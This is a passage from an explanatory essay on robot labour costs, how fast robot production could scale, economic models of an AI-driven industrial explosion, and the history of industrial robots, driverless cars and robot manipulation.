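| Maintenance | $0.95 | $4.17 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
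| AI computing | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Supervision | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Integration | $0.46 | $2.00 |
| Total | about $4 | about $12 |

At $4 or $12 an hour, depending on its schedule, the robot would be far cheaper than a person who costs $30 an hour, if it works as fast. At half the speed, it would cost $8 or $24 to do what the person does in an hour. In a country where manual work costs $2 an hour, the robot would be too expensive on either schedule.

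Supervision can affect the cost of robot labour more than the price of the robot does. On the 2,000-hour schedule, a robot that works as fast as a person is cheaper than the person once each supervisor can look after two robots. If the robot works at half that speed, each supervisor has to look after at least nine. Reliable software can therefore make robot labour cheaper by reducing the supervision it needs, even if the hardware stays the same price.

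Remote-controlled robots are harder to make cheap, because each one normally needs its own operator. Knuhtsen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that a teleoperated G1 can already move light warehouse containers more cheaply than a $30-an-hour worker. They assume that the robot works two shifts, lasts two years, has no resale value and needs a service contract worth 15 per cent of its price. It has to cool down often, so it works only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

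If two shifts total 4,000 hours a year and the service fee is yearly, the robot and its service cost about $4.40 an hour. Once cooling time is included, the robot is cheaper than the $30-an-hour worker only if its operator costs less than about $11 to $16 an hour. The company would have to hire operators where wages are lower, or let one operator switch to a second robot while the first cools. These are also early estimates for an easy job, with light loads and time to retry after a mistake.

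As robots get cheaper, further price cuts reduce the total cost by less and less, because the other costs remain. The table below keeps the earlier assumptions except for the robot's price and maintenance cost.

| Price of robot | Total per hour, day and night | Total per hour, 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $9.70 | $37.00 |
| $25,000 (Brooks's limit) | $4.00 | $12.00 |
| $10,700 (Todd, after ten doublings) | $2.90 | $7.20 |
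| $2,000 (Todd's eventual price) | $2.20 | $4.30 |

For a robot that works day and night, Brooks's price and Todd's after ten doublings differ by only about $1.10 an hour. From the first row to the last, the robot's price falls 50-fold, but the cost of its work on that schedule falls only about fourfold. So even if robot prices fell by a steady percentage each year, the cost of robot labour would fall by a smaller percentage each year unless AI computing, supervision and integration became cheaper at the same pace.

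## How fast robots can be built, and what changes when robots build them

Even cheap, capable robots have to be built in factories, and most of the factories that a robot workforce would need don't exist yet. Denain and Rivière ask how fast output could grow if robots learned to do most manual work within the next few years. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which forecasts of explosive growth depend on.

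### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid output will keep doubling every six months, which would give the world about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and few buyers so far have wanted humanoids for useful work. They find the quadruped trend more reliable because it starts from a larger base and customers use those robots for useful work.

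If robots could suddenly do most manual jobs, customers would want far more of them than factories could make. To estimate how manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière collected six cases in which a war raised demand for a complex product. A growth factor of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column divides the later growth factor by the earlier one.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
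|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

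Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the fastest and slowest cases. Rubber output more than quadrupled each year, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build, even with enormous government funding. The drone makers began in small workshops rather than ordinary factories and reached over 2 million drones a year.

Quadrupeds show how the range works. A doubling every ten months is a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. A shock would multiply that by 1.4 to 2.2, giving a factor of 3.2 to 5.1. The new doubling time follows from:

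doubling time in months = 12 / log₂(yearly growth factor)

This gives about seven months for the weaker shock and five for the stronger. The table shows the same calculation for the other robots. The calculation for humanoids uses the nine-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027.

| Kind | Made in 2025 | Doubling time without a shock | Doubling time after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
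| Humanoid | 16,000 | 9 months | 7 to 5 months |
| Quadruped | 81,000 | 10 months | 7 to 5 months |
| Drone | 16 million | 33 months | 14 to 8 months |
| Wheeled robot | 33 million | 42 months | 16 to 8 months |
| Industrial arm | 570,000 | 98 months | 20 to 10 months |

Wartime production may be a poor guide, because robot production could grow faster or slower. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have stronger reasons to remove every obstacle. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and the car makers didn't have to persuade anyone to buy them. A robot can also work well without causing a demand shock. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee gives the example of Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since,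 but the robots still aren't everywhere, probably because they need maintenance and the profit on each delivery is small.

The wartime surges also lasted only a few years, and output dropped sharply once the orders stopped. They are good evidence that production of complicated machines can double every six to twelve months for a while, but not that it can keep doing so for decades.

### Factories and gearboxes

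Building a new factory delays the response to a shock. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from the start of construction to its first trial cars, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for robot factories in China if money isn't a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, the plant where Agility Robotics makes its humanoid, to estimate how many factories large-scale humanoid production would need. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for car plants. Making ten million humanoids a year would then require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

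That estimate depends on a target far below which RoboFab now operates, at 150 to 500 robots a year. At 500 a year, ten million humanoids would need about 250 of those giant factories instead of 20. Robot makers will surely use their space better as orders grow, but nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at the assumed density.

Most parts are plentiful, since other industries already buy cameras, bearings and batteries in large numbers. The next table shows how many humanoids a year the world's current output of the scarcer parts could supply if no other industry bought any.

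| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often used in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and precise joint encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. The humanoid in this calculation has simple hands and needs six reducers, so that supply is enough for at most 500,000 robots a year. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most companies chose hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But early customers in warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands.

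Reducer output can grow because making reducers requires micrometre precision but, unlike making computer chips, doesn't require clean rooms. Existing expansion plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a sudden surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

They then combine the two constraints. If the shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and these would be the yearly rates of production at the end of 2030:

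| Kind | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime growth rates alone would have given 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. Allowing for limits on factories and gearboxes cuts the forecast by half or more, to 5 to 10 million. Growth would still be very fast, with output doubling every six to eight months for three years from about 200,000 a year when the shock began.

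### A billion robots from car factories

Todd's estimate is at least a hundred times as high. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. The same weight would make 1.7 billion robots of 80 kilograms. Todd assumes that half the capacity would be lost in converting the factories, which leaves roughly a billion robots a year, and he thinks companies could reach that rate in under five years.

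Measuring capacity by weight explains much of the gap. A car plant that can shape and join a tonne of steel can't necessarily produce a dozen robots' worth of small joints. Measuring by floor space instead gives less than a tenth of Todd's figure. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot per year, so the world's car factories have roughly 900 million square feet. At Denain and Rivière's rate of 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, they would make about 80 million humanoids a year.

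The gap is even larger for precision parts. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what suppliers make now. Todd acknowledges that a particular sensor or other input might hold production back, and he asks readers who know manufacturing for better information.

The forecasts also cover different periods, one three years and the other five. If reducer output kept growing 10- to 30-fold every three years, the pace Denain and Rivière consider possible after a shock, it would be enough for 23 to 145 million humanoids a year after five years, and for a billion a year after seven to ten. If growth could continue for that long, the forecasts are much closer in timing than the hundredfold difference in output suggests.

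Todd's five-year estimate also leaves out help from AI, so that help doesn't explain the gap between the two headline figures. He adds it afterwards, guessing that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones. He calculates that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of yearly doubling. If he is right about the speedup, AI would shorten that to somewhere between two and eight years.

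For the end of 2030, Denain and Rivière's range is much better supported, because it is based on a count of the parts a robot needs. Todd's billion is closer to an upper limit on what the car industry's materials would allow. Lee disagrees with the optimists mostly about when a working prototype will arrive. He doubts that anyone will soon have a humanoid with human abilities, but he expects only 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. Starting from a single prototype, that is 27 to 30 doublings, or one every four to nine months.

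### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The supply of factory workers would hardly limit the expansion to ten million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Companies can hire that many, so replacing them with robots would add little output at first, although robots could also work through the night. Robot labour becomes essential when growth requires more workers than the economy has.

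Human labour limits growth today because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubles its machines without doubling its workforce gets much less than twice the output. If robots could do all the work, a country could keep doubling its machines and its robot workforce together. Output would then grow exponentially, because each increase would be proportional to current output.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect this to happen in three stages:

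1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work while AI tells them how, perhaps through a phone's camera and an earpiece. This stage needs no better robots.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines take over the physical work, including the work of making more robots. A single robot wouldn't copy itself. A network of mines, factories and machines would together produce another such network.
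3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things from tiny components, because small objects take less time to make.

They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI guidance might make the average worker twice as productive, close to the level of today's best workers. Better management might triple the average firm's output, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round down to 10.

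The threefold gain for firms looks too high. According to the third part of Damon Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the 90th-percentile factory produces only about 50 per cent more than the average one from the same inputs, and only about a third of such differences come from things AI could improve. That would make the gain roughly 17 per cent and reduce the total for the first stage from twelvefold to less than fivefold. A commenter on Forethought's note also doubts that the manual workforce could double quickly, arguing that many office workers would choose unemployment benefits or a basic income over manual work.

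The gain from the first stage would come only once, however large it was. If output rose tenfold over five years, it would grow by an average of 58 per cent a year, but that exponential growth couldn't last long because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

In the second stage, the number of robots could keep doubling. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-replicating robots might initially take about a year to double, although the estimate at the end of their appendix is "a few years". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was high. Over a decade, doubling every year would multiply the stock by about 1,000, compared with about 10 for doubling every three years.

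They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in a little over five years.

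This growth would be faster than exponential until it reached some physical limit. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?* If humanoids ran on 100 watts each, as people do, and used 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the planet could power about 100 trillion of them. Growth on Earth would have to stop around that number, if not sooner.

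### How Binder gets a doubling every year

Binder based his estimate on data about existing factories. The American government publishes input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. Binder used the tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and assumed that robots and computers did all the work and that technology was otherwise unchanged.

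An economy with a single product shows the method. Suppose it makes x units a year. It uses up a units of input for each unit it makes, and needs k units of machinery for each unit of yearly output. A share δ of that machinery wears out every year. If people consume nothing and the economy grows at rate g, everything it makes has to go to one of three uses:

x = ax + δkx + gkx

The terms on the right are the inputs, the replacement of worn-out machinery and the new machinery. Dividing by x and solving for g gives:

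g = (1 − a)/k − δ

With invented values of a = 0.4, k = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, g is 0.65 a year, so output doubles every ln 2 / 0.65 years, or about 13 months. If the economy had the same factories but people consumed half of its output, g would fall to (1 − 0.4 − 0.5)/0.8 − 0.1, or 0.025, and output would take about 28 years to double.

For many industries, a, k and δ become tables of numbers, because steelmaking uses electricity and machinery while machinery uses steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together. Binder calculated that rate and then added costs and delays one at a time. His technical series, in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the growth rates behind these doubling times:

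| Included in the calculation | Factories run as now | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
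| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The last row uses economists' standard model of saving. Binder expects owners of automated factories to reinvest more than that model predicts, because competitors who reinvest everything would soon overtake them. If they reinvest half of output, he calculates a doubling every 20 months.

The cost of robots hardly affects how quickly the economy doubles. At $30,000, a robot that does the work of a $30-an-hour employee pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. The economy still takes about a year to double, because each extra robot needs machine tools, buildings, metal and electricity. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot factories account for only 1.4 per cent of output, while machinery accounts for 17 per cent, up from 1 per cent today.

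This weakens Davidson and Hadshar's case for acceleration. They assume that if robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. In Binder's calculation, making the robots and their computers free raises the growth rate by only about a tenth. Growth would speed up as Davidson and Hadshar describe only if factories, power stations and machine tools became cheaper too. They accept in a caveat that another kind of equipment could hold growth back if its cost fell more slowly.

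Better methods could speed up the whole economy somewhat. In the third part of his series, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, and replaces machines built to last for decades with cheaper ones. His central estimate is then a doubling every four to eight months, though he is less sure of some of these changes.

### The years before regular doubling

Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to grow at this rate immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest path from the current American economy if people's consumption stays the same. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

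| Energy output compared with today | Factories run as now | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

If factories run as they do now, the three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. Even with no change in technology, the doublings get shorter because the economy shifts towards the industries that matter most for growth. Growth may therefore look faster than exponential at first, but the doubling time settles once the shift is complete. Realistic construction delays lengthen the first doubling on the round-the-clock schedule from 2.4 to about 4 years.

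In Binder's projection, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after AI can fully automate the economy. He finds this broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's projection of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The agreement is useful because he reasons from national accounts and they reason from gearbox supplies, but their timeline starts when robots can do most manual work.

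Binder also found that converting existing factories would bring the first doubling of energy output forward by only a few months, even if nothing were lost in the conversion, because most buildings and machines are either housing or already in use. Todd's converted car plants could still produce robots sooner, but they wouldn't provide the power stations and mines that a much larger economy needs.

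### Objections and replies

**Some parts may be too hard to make.** A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expects advanced computer chips to be the main obstacle, because making them is extremely complex and new equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the machinery an automated economy needs, so it could spend far more on them. He admits that he hasn't studied the industry in detail and that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. The commenter's doubt seems reasonable, since a table of purchases shows how much an industry spends but not whether ten times the money would buy ten times the chips.

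Lee also argues that chipmaking relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every chip industry employee vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the employees are still there, because it would be profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out much of the rest by trial and error.

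**People may still have to do some of the work.** Jones and Tonetti argue in a preliminary paper that even when machines do most tasks, output depends on "weak links", their term for the tasks still done by slowly improving human labour. Binder replies that automation frees people to do these tasks. If people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks. If people had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, which is between two and three doublings.

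This reply treats workers as interchangeable. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile who can do whatever the robots there can't, and that jobs like climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors are spread across the world. An economy could run short of people with the right skills in the right places long before it had grown 20-fold.

**Raw materials and energy may run short.** Another commenter on Forethought's note objected that robot factories need energy and minerals, whose prices would soar. Binder finds that worse ore would matter little. Copper mines might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output. He is more concerned about oil, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves.

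Running around the clock, the economy would double about every 18 months with solar power and batteries, every 17 with nuclear power, and every 11 with fossil fuels. The solar figure is probably optimistic, because it includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a commenter that this was not nearly enough.

**The industry that takes longest to reproduce its equipment limits growth.** An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself. The whole economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds the longest payback times in energy production. Solar power's is 1.57 years, so growth can't exceed 0.64 a year, however quickly robots assemble other robots.

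Removing one limit on growth soon exposes another. If energy were free, Binder's fastest fossil-fuelled economy would grow at a rate of 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, because machine tools and steel would then limit its growth. He calculates that thin, short-lived solar panels could eventually let energy production double within weeks, but accepts that production of robots, chips and complex machinery might grow more slowly and is harder to analyse.

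Delays limit acceleration too. Suppose machinery produces new machinery at a rate r, but each new machine takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies:

g = r · e^(−gτ)

The table shows what happens when engineers make the machinery twice as productive.

| Delay | Doubling time at r = 0.8 | Doubling time at r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8.5 months |
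| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Doubling productivity halves the doubling time if there is no construction delay, but cuts it by less than a third if the delay is two years. Better technology would therefore speed up growth much less than Davidson and Hadshar's rule implies, unless AI also shortened construction.

**Governments may forbid the expansion.** Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't. This is his least certain reply, since it predicts how governments will behave, which his tables can't test. Even if no government forbade the robots, permits that added two years to every project would make the economy grow much more slowly.

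**There may not be enough demand for so much output.** Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. In Binder's model hardly anyone has to, because most of the output is machinery for further growth. Somebody still has to want that growth, and a different commenter suggested that whoever controls the AI might want it for an economic or military arms race, or to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion. Binder also estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings.

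### When the loop closes

Robots already help to build robots in some factories, but that isn't enough for exponential growth. Suppose a robot lasts L years, and making one takes h years of robot labour, including the robot's share of the work in mines, power stations and machine factories. If a share u of all robots does this work, the number of robots grows at a rate of:

g = u/h − 1/L

For example, let h be six months and let half of all robots work on making more. Each year, that half builds as many robots as already exist. If a robot lasts three years, a third of the stock wears out each year, so g is 0.67 and the number doubles about every year. If a robot lasts only one year, every new robot replaces a worn-out one and the number never grows. Whether the number grows at all therefore depends on how long robots last, which software can do little to change.

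The formula also assumes that robots can do every job in the chain, including repairs. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, so each robot takes 0.05 years of human labour, and ten million people are available. They can support at most 200 million new robots a year. Annual output would grow exponentially until it reached that limit, then stay constant. If robots last three years, the number in use would level off at 600 million.

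Automating the research wouldn't remove this limit unless it led to robots that could do the remaining tenth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Steady exponential growth in robot numbers therefore requires machines that can make and maintain everything in their own supply chain, owners who keep reinvesting, and supplies of energy and chips that double as quickly as the number of robots. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if the whole chain also keeps getting cheaper or faster to build.

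## What sixty-five years of robots show

Nobody has yet built a supply chain that robots can run by themselves, so forecasters can't test predictions of explosive growth directly, but they can look at how earlier robots spread. Factories have used robots since 1961, and the robot industry has since gone through very fast growth, a twenty-year plateau and a second boom.

### Factory arms

The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. It stacked hot metal parts by repeating movements stored on a magnetic drum. *Robot History*, a timeline by the International Federation of Robotics, notes that the machine cost $65,000 to make and sold for $18,000. By 1969 Unimates allowed a car plant to automate over 90 per cent of its body welding, compared with 20 to 40 per cent in traditional plants.

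Early figures from different countries are hard to compare. In 1983, when the US International Trade Commission studied the industry, Japan counted some simple machines as robots that the United States did not. World robot sales passed 81,000 in 1990, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000). That is about 16 doublings in 29 years, starting from a single robot in 1961.

Growth then almost stopped for two decades. Sales were 120,000 robots in 2010 (IFR, *Executive Summary WR 2019 Industrial Robots*, 2019). They were 373,000 in 2019, 12 per cent fewer than the year before (Guerry, *President's Report*, 2020), so about 424,000 were sold in 2018.

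| Period | Yearly installations | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1990 | 1 to 81,000 | 48% | 1.8 years |
| 1990–2010 | 81,000 to 120,000 | 2% | 35 years |
| 2010–2018 | 120,000 to 424,000 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 2018–2025 | 424,000 to 600,000 | 5% | 14 years |

No single exponential curve fits these figures. Growth from 1990 to 2025 averaged one doubling every 12 years, but the industry grew much more slowly than that for twenty years and much faster for the next eight.

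The plateau began with a recession. Sales fell by a third between 1990 and 1993, mostly because Japan, then by far the largest market, bought fewer robots. Sales recovered to 85,000 robots in 1997 and fell again in 1998, when South Korean sales dropped by 75 per cent. Outside Japan and South Korea, sales grew by 21 per cent in 1996, 35 per cent in 1997 and 16 per cent in 1998. But Japanese factories already had so many robots that over two-thirds of those they bought in 1997 replaced old ones. The global financial crisis cut world sales to 60,000 in 2009, about half the usual level.

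Robots kept improving throughout the plateau. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) reports that, adjusted for quality, a robot cost less than a quarter as much in 2005 as in 1990. Yearly sales rose by only about 40 per cent over the same period. Rapid technical progress doesn't guarantee rapid growth in output, at least when the machines remain suited to the same few jobs.

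China led the second boom. Installations in Asia and Australia rose from 70,000 in 2010 to 283,000 in 2018, according to the IFR's *Worldwide distribution of industrial robots* (2019), while those in Europe and the Americas together rose from 48,000 to 131,000. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success to a national strategy that began ten years earlier. The strategy may have prolonged the boom but can't have started it, because Asian installations more than doubled between 2010 and 2015.

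Robot installations have grown much more slowly outside China than world totals suggest. China installed 66,700 robots in 2015, according to Robohub's *IFR's two reports for 2015 show double digit growth for remainder of decade*, and 354,000 in 2025, an average rise of 18 per cent a year. Subtracting China from the world totals leaves about 187,000 installations in 2015 and 246,000 in 2025, a rise of less than 3 per cent a year. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) gives 295,000 Chinese installations for 2024, so almost all of the world's growth in 2025 came from China.

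Robot installations may level off once a country has many robots, as they have in South Korea. The country has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, the most in the world and seven times the global average of 152, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Its yearly installations have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019. World growth thus looks like a series of national S-curves, with installations rising in China as they level off in older markets. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026, up 9 per cent, and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7 per cent a year after 2026.

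The number of robots at work gives a different impression, because it changes slowly. It was about 720,000 in 1998, at least 848,000 in 2004 (an estimate by the UN commission UNECE), about 1.6 million in 2015 and 5 million in 2025. It grew by an average of 3 per cent a year from 1998 to 2004, 6 per cent from 2004 to 2015 and 12 per cent from 2015 to 2025. A forecaster with only these figures might conclude that growth is faster than exponential.

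But this acceleration is largely a delayed effect of the boom in installations. Jurkat and colleagues explain that outside Japan, the federation estimates the number of working robots by adding up the installations of the past 12 years and assuming that every older robot is gone. If installations stayed at 600,000 a year, the estimate would keep rising to 7.2 million and then level off.

### Driverless cars

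Unlike a factory arm, which can repeat the same movement for years, a driverless car has to cope with whatever happens on a public road. In 1987 Brooks heard a talk in which the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Most people began to consider driverless cars practical only twenty years later, after the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest run by the American military's research agency. In 2012 Brooks rode in a Google prototype along a Californian motorway and safely back to the office.

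Cruise, a General Motors company, was the first to run a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. That service began about 35 years after Dickmanns's demonstration and about ten years after Brooks's test ride. Cruise stopped it in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had just hit, and General Motors closed the company a year later.

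Growth since then has been fast, but from a very small start. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, which Brooks expects it to do. Two data points can't show whether growth is exponential or linear. Waymo would reach 50 cities in early 2029 if the number doubles every year, but not until 2034 if it adds five a year.

Waymo is now licensed for up to about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, though its fleet may be smaller. In late 2025 Brooks guessed that it had perhaps 1,000 on the city's roads. He calls even the licensed number tiny compared with all the cars in the city.

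In May 2026 the company cut back its driving on motorways after several safety incidents, although the 1987 demonstration had taken place on a motorway. On 4 July its cars contributed to traffic jams that lasted for hours across northern San Francisco.

Waymo's cars still depend on three groups of people, according to Brooks: customer agents passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. The remote staff do not steer continuously, so one person can help many cars. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether driverless taxis make a profit.

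A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed a weakness of this arrangement. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. They crossed over 7,000 dark junctions that day, and sent so many requests at once that replies came late and waiting cars blocked the streets. Brooks concludes that Waymo didn't have enough people on duty.

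The same could happen to other robots. A company with one supervisor for every 50 robots can run them cheaply on an ordinary day, but if a network fault leaves them all needing help at once, it needs many more supervisors. This is less of a problem for robots that can simply stop. Brooks's company sells warehouse robots that have no remote operators, and a worker can redirect one by taking hold of its handlebar.

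### Handling objects and walking

In 1961, the year of the first Unimate, Heinrich Ernst at MIT built a computer-controlled arm that could stack blocks. The federation's timeline includes many later feats that still sound modern. In 1974, a robot hand from the Japanese company Kawasaki used touch and force sensing to guide pins into holes, one per second. In 1980, a system at the University of Rhode Island picked randomly arranged parts out of a bin. In 1981, three robots with a camera system at a General Motors foundry sorted up to 1,400 castings an hour.

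These machines performed one task very well, but engineers had to design the equipment and programs for that task. The main advance since then is that robots can learn other tasks more easily.

| Ability | Before robots learned their own policies | With learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pins into holes | One a second in 1974, with a specially designed hand | 99% success within eight tries in 2026, after coding agents developed the policy |
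| Taking parts out of a bin | Laboratory demonstration in 1980 | 96% success by humanoids in trials at car factories in 2026 |
| Walking on two legs | Slow and halting in Atlas in 2015 | Fluid in the newest Atlas |
| Household tasks such as using a key | Seemed beyond current methods in 2025 | 11 of 15 completed within months, with average success of 52% |

Robots are hardly faster at putting pins into holes than they were fifty years ago, but teaching them a new task takes far less effort than it did three years ago. That change began in 2023 with models such as Google's RT-2 and continued with Generalist's models in 2025 and 2026.

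Walking improved in a similar way after 2015, when Atlas robots competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in disaster-response tasks. Robots' bodies improved along with the training methods, so software explains only part of the improvement.

Robot hands have changed much less. The two-fingered gripper of the mid-1960s is still standard in factories, and Physical Intelligence used simple pincers for its household tasks. Progress in handling objects has come in steps. Engineers first built machines that were each very good at one job, and then learned policies sharply increased the number of jobs one machine could do. Three years of results are too few to tell whether that increase is the start of an exponential trend or will end in another plateau.

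Robots still have difficulty moving around in homes. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs, clutter and narrow gaps. He said the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He also had not seen a robot that could repeatedly help an old person out of bed or onto a toilet.

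Brooks also recalls a 2019 film, made by a carmaker and a humanoid company, in which a humanoid got out of a van and carried a parcel up three steps. He still knows of no plausible demonstration of this on an ordinary, untidy street. Food delivery robots need at least three people for each delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out and a remote operator in case of trouble. Robots have made progress at handling objects despite these limits, because handling an object is a different problem from reaching it.

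### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks argues that people often predict the wrong dates because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | Time | Brooks's example |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first models in 1943 to their success at labelling images in 2012 |
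| An idea becomes famous | Can be under a year | "AI agents", which went from no bus advertisements in San Francisco in mid-2025 to a great many in 2026 |
| A finished product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | Over 50 years of use at scale | Home electricity, air travel and container shipping |

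Brooks expects a gold rush after a successful demonstration, and recent releases of robot models fit that pattern. Generalist released three models between November 2025 and August 2026, and Google DeepMind released two versions of its own model four months apart.

Factory arms fit his estimate for the whole economy. After 64 years, factories have roughly one robot for every 66 employees. They are important for carmakers but have not transformed most manual work.

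The driverless car fits Brooks's time scales less well. He uses it as an example of slow adoption and counts from 1987, but he defines adoption as the time from a well-engineered product to mass use, and nobody had such a car in 1987. Most of the delay came between the demonstration and the product, a stage that none of his four time scales covers.

That stage has varied greatly in length. The federation's timeline includes two other cases. Shakey, which researchers in California developed between 1966 and 1972, was the first robot to find its way intelligently with a camera. HelpMate, one of the first mobile robots to plan its own routes at work, carried supplies in hospitals from 1988.

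| Machine | Demonstration | Regular use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | 1959 | 1961 | 2 years |
| Mobile robot that plans its route indoors | 1972 | 1988 | 16 years |
| Driverless car | 1987 | By 2023 | About 35 years |

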